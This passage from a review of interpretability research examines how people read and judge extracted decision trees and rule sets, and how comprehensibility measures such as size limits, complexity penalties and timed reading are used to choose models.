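| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

On average, people did not prefer shorter rules in any subject, and for cities and mushrooms they leaned towards the longer ones. The mushroom result is the strongest but rests on only ten pairs. The analysis also treated every judgment as independent, although 84 people supplied the 250 judgments on mushrooms. The evidence is therefore weaker than it appears from the p-values, which were below 0.01 for all the significant results.

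The last column shows the results of testing one explanation, that people misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who are both. A reader who interprets a rule this way will think each added condition makes it cover more cases. The entry quiz in the second experiment also required participants to recognise that a rule with two mutually exclusive conditions can never apply. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. However, this quiz also excluded far more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the remaining participants may have been more careful in general.

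Relevance explains more of people's preference for some rules over others. Other participants rated how relevant each feature or condition was to the outcome. For cities, the preference for a rule correlated at 0.31 with the rating of its most relevant condition. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant feature but slightly negative for the features' average relevance. One convincing condition thus seems to be enough, even if the others add little, and a long rule has more chances to contain one. There was no such effect for traffic accidents. The researchers also tested whether people prefer rules about well-known things, using the prominence of the matching Wikipedia articles, and found no significant effect.

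Researchers have related the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The comparison is loose, because a longer rule can be more reliable. Fewer cases meet its conditions, but a larger share of those cases may belong to the predicted class.

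In another experiment, participants made the clearer error of ignoring sample size. For each film rule, they saw how many films met its conditions and how often its prediction was right. One rule predicted a bad rating for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995 (52%). Another added the condition that the film came out in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). With a sample of 55, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the second rule's slightly higher percentage is not evidence that it is better. Yet participants tended to prefer rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), and their preferences were not significantly correlated with the number of films (−0.08).

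This matters for displays that show how often each extracted rule agrees with the network. Readers may trust a rule with 100% agreement on six cases more than one with 97% on a thousand. Printing the number of cases next to the percentage is probably not enough to prevent this.

### Why size hurts in one test and not in the other

The preference for longer rules is consistent with the reading tests in which people did worse with larger models, because Fürnkranz and colleagues asked how plausible the rules were and did not ask anyone to classify a mushroom. People should be faster with the short mushroom rule in any test, but they can still doubt that smell alone shows that a mushroom is safe to eat.

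The plausibility experiments varied size by adding a few conditions to a single rule, while most reading tests enlarged a whole tree or rule set. People who like a rule with four conditions might not like a list with forty rules.

Familiar content can affect performance as well as belief, and may have done so in the trees that Confalonieri and colleagues built from general concepts. Readers in the 2016 tree survey preferred meaningful names, but in the experiment on logic programs by Schmid and colleagues, such names did not consistently lead to faster answers.

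### Confidence in answers the model does not support

A reader's confidence is informative if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Participants in the 2011 comparison of tables, trees and rules had some sense of which questions were difficult, but the model contained an answer to every question. Confidence is a much worse guide when people draw conclusions that the model does not support.

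In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this on 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Half worked with a decision tree and half with a logistic regression model, both predicting the risk of a disease. Each participant saw four explanations of the model: its full structure, a bar chart of feature importance, a plot of how two features changed the prediction, and a counterfactual stating a change that would have led to a better result.

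For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart shows how much the model relies on body mass index, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

For statements that could be judged from the explanation, 85% of answers were correct with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full structure. People did much worse on statements that could not be judged from it. Even with the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not tell, little more than the third expected from guessing. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on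 average.

Readers of the decision tree tended to assume that the feature in the top question was the most important. The lending policy shows that this assumption can be wrong. One of its trees starts with past defaults and another starts with the guarantor, but both give the same answer for every applicant. If all combinations are equally common, changing the answer about defaults changes the decision for three quarters of applicants, while changing the answer about the guarantor changes it for only one quarter. A reader who made this assumption about the tree that starts with the guarantor would wrongly conclude that the guarantor matters more than past defaults. Participants recognised the limits of an explanation less often with the tree than with the regression model, perhaps because the tree looked simpler.

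For all four explanations, when the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement true or false, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. When it did not give enough information, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognized that they could not tell. This second difference was significant for the bar chart and the full structure.

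The answer options could explain part of this reversal. Someone who is unsure may pick "cannot infer", and would then count as correct with low confidence. Xuan and colleagues checked whether the least confident participants chose this option more often and found only a small difference (1.95 times against an average of 1.875). But that check compares different people, and a participant may still choose the option out of uncertainty on the questions they find hardest.

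Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also more misleading, but their results support this less clearly than the title suggests. The full structure was the hardest explanation to understand, yet people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easiest explanations. Only the counterfactual explanation differed clearly from the others in how often people recognised its limits.

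The finding on confidence still applies to anyone who reads an extracted tree. Suppose the lender's tree has no question about age, and an auditor concludes that the network ignores age. The tree does not support that conclusion, because the network may use age in cases where its output differs from the tree's. A survey limited to questions the tree can answer would not reveal the mistake.

### Ratings and simplified tasks against real decisions

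In most reading tests, people work out a model's output, on the assumption that this shows how useful the model would be in practice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a given percentage. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

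In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both a recommendation and an explanation from the AI. Everyone who saw explanations used both types.

| | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar meals | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
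| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred explanations that showed ingredients. In the prediction task, correctness did not differ between the two explanations. In the decision task, people noticed the AI's errors significantly more often with the similar meals, the explanation they liked less. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

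The researchers think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when deciding about a meal they can just accept its recommendation. Participants found the list of ingredients more demanding, so they may have trusted the AI instead of working through the list. People made the right decision 74% of the time with either kind of explanation, compared with 68% when they saw only the recommendation. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the explanations helped people but did not make them better than the AI.

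Interviews can have the same problem as prediction tasks. When 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay more attention than they otherwise would have.

These explanations were pictures and lists, so the results can't show whether trees or rules would help with real decisions. But they do show that a high score for tracing cases through a tree may not carry over to a loan officer who can see the tree's answer and doesn't need to trace anything. Ratings also may not show whether people notice when a model is wrong, even where they track the effort of reading, as in the 2016 tree survey.

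Trust is the least safe rating to rely on when the model is a copy. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw explanations that either revealed a black box's bias or hid it behind a misleading account of how the model worked. People trusted the black box almost ten times as much when the explanation was misleading. An extracted model with low fidelity could accidentally have the same effect if it shows readers something more believable than what the network does.

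## Using comprehensibility measures to choose or build the model

Besides evaluating a finished model, a developer can use the measures described so far to decide which model to build or which of several candidates to give to readers. The simplest way is to limit the model's size. Developers can also penalise complexity, time people as they read the candidates, or train a second model to predict how well people will understand each one. Trepan Reloaded also builds a preference for readability into its algorithm by favouring general concepts as the tree grows.

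### Limiting the size of the tree

With a size limit, the algorithm looks for the most accurate or most faithful model that stays under a given number of parts. Trepan's limit of 15 questions works this way. Such limits are usually conventions, but *Comprehensive Decision Tree Models in Bioinformatics* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2012) required its trees to fit on a screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels, so that nobody had to scroll or zoom.

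Their method adjusts the settings of C4.5 without using accuracy. It searches for the lightest pruning at which the drawing fits. If no amount of pruning is enough, it allows only two answers per question, which makes the tree narrower, and searches again. As a last resort, it requires more training cases in every leaf. If the result has only one or two leaves, the method starts again from an unpruned tree, so it sometimes produces a larger tree than the default settings do.

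On 40 standard data sets, the default trees were more accurate on 21, the fitted trees on 16, and the two tied on 3. The advantage of the default trees was statistically significant (p = 0.022). It disappeared on the 16 data sets with only two classes, and some of the losses elsewhere were enormous:

| Data set | Classes | Leaves, default | Leaves, fitted | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
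| German credit | 2 | 89 | 7 | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Waveforms | 3 | 296 | 17 | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Soybean diseases | 19 | 61 | 11 | 92.0% | 61.5% |
| Printed capital letters | 26 | 1,165 | 13 | 88.0% | 29.4% |

A tree with 13 leaves can predict at most 13 of the 26 letters, so it misclassifies all the others. This problem doesn't arise with two classes. On 30 further two-class data sets from bioinformatics, the fitted trees were significantly more accurate than the default ones (p = 0.002). On one of these, about whether proteins dissolve, the fitted tree had 13 leaves and was 75.9% accurate, while the default tree had 111 leaves and was 72.2% accurate. The larger tree had apparently learned chance patterns in the training data.

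A lender with two possible outcomes might therefore lose no accuracy by limiting the size of a tree learned from data. The result may not apply to trees extracted by Trepan, because its artificial cases make chance patterns less likely. Cutting the lower branches of those trees could reduce fidelity more.

The method may also not have kept trees within its limit of 1,280 pixels. The published average width of the fitted trees exceeds that limit for 19 of the 40 data sets. Some of these figures are probably errors, though, because the tree for the letters data set is listed as 63,344 pixels wide with only 13 leaves, almost exactly the width of the default tree with 1,165 leaves.

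Stiglic and colleagues ran a user study that timed 14 master's students as they built trees that fitted on one screen. The automatic method was significantly faster than manual tuning on two of three data sets. Nobody answered questions about the trees, so the study doesn't show that the fitted ones were easier to read. A limit in pixels could even make trees harder to read, because a developer could fit more leaves on the screen by replacing a long name like "years at current address" with "A12". Readers in the 2016 tree survey preferred meaningful names.

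Any other count can serve as the limit or the target. Cicalese, Laber and Molinaro (2022) propose keeping the average number of attributes needed to explain a classification low. This measure would count income once for a path with three questions about income.

### Subtracting a penalty

A size limit treats a tree with 2 leaves and one with 15 as equally good, provided both are under the limit. A penalty instead makes every additional part pay for itself in accuracy. The method for learning rule sets that Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2016 has the most explicit version. It first collects combinations of conditions that occur in at least 1% of the training cases, and then chooses among the rules that these combinations can form. Write M for the number of combinations, L for the length of the longest and N for the number of training cases. The score of a rule set has seven terms:

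- f₁ = M − number of rules
- f₂ = L × M − total number of conditions
- f₃ = N × M² − overlap between rules for the same class
- f₄ = N × M² − overlap between rules for different classes
- f₅ = number of classes that have at least one rule
- f₆ = N × M − number of cases that rules cover but classify wrongly
- f₇ = number of cases that at least one rule classifies correctly

The method counts overlap in cases and adds it up over all pairs of rules. The algorithm looks for the rule set with the highest total

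λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λ₇f₇

where each λ is a weight of zero or more. The first five terms concern readability and the last two concern accuracy.

The lending policy shows how the terms can conflict. Suppose there are eight applicants, one for each combination of features. The two approval rules have four conditions in total and overlap on one applicant, who has no default, a high income and a guarantor. Adding "income is not high" to the guarantor rule removes the overlap, which raises f₃ by 1, but also adds a condition, which lowers f₂ by 1. The longer rule scores higher if λ₃ is greater than λ₂.

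With 800 applicants in the same proportions, the overlap is 100 applicants, and the longer rule scores better if 100 × λ₃ is greater than λ₂. The same weights can therefore produce longer rules just because the lender has more data. The longer rule doesn't help the reader, because both rules approve and so didn't conflict. A developer could avoid this by setting λ₃ to zero and penalising only overlap between rules that disagree.

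Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best predictions on 5% of the data, among those that kept the model to at most 15 rules, an average of at most 10 conditions per rule and at most 10% overlap. So in practice their method combined penalties with limits, and it did not use readers to set the weights.

They removed some terms and reran the method on their medical data to see what each term contributed. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.

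| Objective | AUC | Rules | Conditions per rule | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 61.2 | 12 | 3.2 | 9% |
| Without the terms for rule count and length | 63.6 | 14 | 6.9 | 4% |
| Without the terms for overlap | 61.0 | 11 | 3.5 | 16% |
| Without the term for classes | 59.3 | 10 | 3.1 | 1% |

The penalties on rule count and length lowered AUC by about 2.4 points and cut the average rule to less than half its length. They also increased the overlap, because a short rule applies to more cases. Without the term for classes, the model left out a rare blood cancer. CN2, an older algorithm with no such penalties, reached an AUC of 64.8 but produced 38 rules with almost 10 conditions each.

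In the user study, students understood the full version better than a rule list, but they did not read the versions with terms removed, so it is unknown which penalties helped readers. It is also unknown whether the students would have done just as well with rules twice as long.

The method is also relatively demanding to compute, according to Filip and Kliegr's *PyIDS*, which offers an implementation that is up to several orders of magnitude faster. No known practical algorithm always finds the best rule set, so the original algorithm guarantees only a score that is, on average, at least about two fifths of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because constants in the formulas can make up almost all of the score. The lending policy has 26 possible combinations of conditions, so with eight applicants and equal weights, the constants add up to 11,128 points. The best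 rule set can score at most 10 more, so a model with no rules would reach 99.9% of the maximum.

For extraction, fidelity has to replace the accuracy terms. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) optimise both fidelity to the black box and interpretability, producing a few compact rule sets that each describe one region of the data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed this into the method whose rule sets readers in the depression study understood somewhat better than a rule list.

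Developers could use reading tests to set the weights for each kind of complexity. Lage and colleagues intended their 2019 experiments with alien recipes and drugs as a guide to which kinds to penalise. The times in those experiments suggest that a method that can define new concepts should penalise each one five or six times as heavily as an additional line. The ratio would be only about 1.4 to 2.3 based on the 2018 times. The concept penalty is larger in both rounds, but how much larger depends on which experiment the developer trusts.

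### How a penalty can pick the wrong version

A developer might score each version of the lending policy by counting its disagreements with the network and adding a penalty λ for every written condition. All versions agree with the network on every applicant, so their scores differ only in the penalty. The rule list has three written conditions, for a penalty of 3λ, and the rule set has four, for a penalty of 4λ. The developer would therefore choose the list over the set for any positive λ.

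The list has one fewer condition only because "else" replaces the missing one, and a reader who has to say who gets a loan must put it back. The list is quicker to use for an applicant with a past default, but its penalty would still be lower if hardly any applicant had one. The penalty is lower still for an oblique rule such as the points system for the lending policy, which has a single condition and so a penalty of only λ, even though it requires arithmetic.

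Counting differently can reverse the result. When Lakkaraju and colleagues measure the length of a rule in a list, they include the conditions of all earlier rules. The three lines of the lending list then have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6, compared with 4 for the rule set.

Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, goes further and multiplies the cost of an ordered list by a factor for its length. In the basic version of the formula,

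effort = s × W × α

where s is the number of rules including the default, W is the average cost of a rule, and α is (s + 1)/2 for an ordered list and 1 for an unordered set. A simple condition costs 2 points and a default rule costs nothing. The lending list has an effort of 4 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 15. The rule set, if its default is also free, has an effort of 3 × 2.67 × 1 = 8.

This formula rates the set as much easier than the list. CREP, which is also meant to account for the order of rules, rates the list as easier (2.0 against 3.0). Two formulas designed for the same problem thus give opposite results, and neither result is based on observing readers.

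Sabbatini adds exponents that raise or lower each part of the cost for different kinds of user, such as a domain expert who dislikes long lists but tolerates complicated rules. In a trial with six ways of classifying iris flowers, none was the easiest for all five user profiles. The profiles were invented, with every exponent set to 0.7, 1 or 1.3, so the trial shows how the formula behaves, but the formula still needs to be tested with real users.

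### Choosing by measured reading time

A developer can time readers directly instead of choosing a formula. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) search a large collection of sufficiently accurate models for the one people read fastest. In statistics, a prior expresses a preference among models before the data are seen, and here that preference comes from people's response times.

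For each of two data sets, they trained 500 decision trees with varied settings, with the aim of a diverse collection. They kept those above a threshold of 95% accuracy for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and 80% for predicting income from census data. The score of a tree is

score = longest allowed time − mean time readers take to work out the tree's answer

with a minimum of zero. Testing hundreds of trees on people would take far too long, so the method estimates most of the times. After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the reading time μ of every untested tree from the times for similar trees, along with the uncertainty σ of the prediction. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to a similar degree. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of μ − σ.

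Suppose one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted time gives 18 and 16, so readers get the second tree, which has the lower value. Its predicted time is longer, but it has a better chance of being very fast.

The readers were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions about each of ten trees that the method chose one after another, and then about two trees chosen by ordinary proxy metrics for comparison. Average answer times fell during the search to roughly those for the comparison trees. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant.

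Practice could explain part of the improvement, since the same people read every tree. As a check, one person took the same quiz ten times and became only about two seconds faster, much less than the differences between trees. But the check involved only one person, and repeating one quiz is a different kind of practice from reading ten trees.

The search ended with different kinds of tree for the two data sets. The trees that readers used fastest had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and the fewest features for the census data. Lage and colleagues conclude that the best proxy varies between data sets. Each result comes from a single search with a handful of readers, so another group might have led to a different result.

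Their simulations, which involved no human readers, support the same point. They treated one proxy as the truth and chose the best tree by another, and the chosen tree could rank very poorly by the first. Measuring the first proxy on a few cases led to better choices than measuring the second on a thousand. However, the simulated measurements were exact for each case, while real people vary a great deal.

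In an earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk, workers took 31.6 seconds on average with a tree that had medium-length paths and 30.9 seconds with one that had long paths, with standard errors of two to three seconds. The groups of 33 and 24 people were too small to distinguish the trees, and a full search with groups of that size would have cost around $1,000. The variation was smaller when the same experts read every tree.

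The threshold determines how much accuracy the method can give up. Some of the mushroom trees were right every time, but the method would choose a tree with 95% accuracy, which misclassifies one mushroom in twenty, over a perfect one if people read it a second faster. The score also ignores whether readers' answers are correct, so a tree that people misread quickly would score well. This did little harm here because readers got more than 85% of answers right, but with a less expert group the search could favour trees that lead people to guess.

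The method can also handle neural networks. It fits a small tree to the network's behaviour around each case, requires the tree to agree with the network on at least 90% of nearby cases, and would time people on these trees. Lage and colleagues tried this on 250 networks that predict forest cover, but used proxy metrics instead of timing people. A network chosen this way would be easy to describe with small trees near each case, but a single tree might not be able to describe all of it.

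### Predicting what readers will understand

Testing readers on every new model is slow, so Cohen Arbiv and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict how well people would understand a decision tree. To get the training data, they taught people to recognise possible cancer cases with different trees and recorded how well they understood each one. For a new problem, the developer can run the predictor on the candidate trees instead of running new experiments, and pick the tree with the highest predicted understanding.

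They also tested the approach on data about Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. People's understanding and their own classifications both improved significantly. Success on a second disease matters because a predictor that worked only for the cancer trees would not save any work.

How well people classified cases is also a better measure for choosing a tree than reading time, because it reflects both the loss from simplifying the tree and the gain from understanding it. A tree that was easy to learn but often wrong should have lowered their results. For an extracted tree, the equivalent would be how often a reader's answer matches the network's. But these people were learning rules for their own use, and a predictor trained on their results might choose too small a tree for someone who can keep looking at the diagram.

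Choosing the tree with the highest prediction also tends to select one that the predictor has overrated. Suppose readers would answer 85% of questions correctly with any of 100 candidate trees, and the predictions are typically off by 3 percentage points in either direction. The highest prediction will then be around 92% or 93%, although readers will do no better with that tree than with the others. The same happens with any estimate that a developer optimises, including average times from a few readers, so the chosen tree needs to be tested on people who played no part in choosing it.
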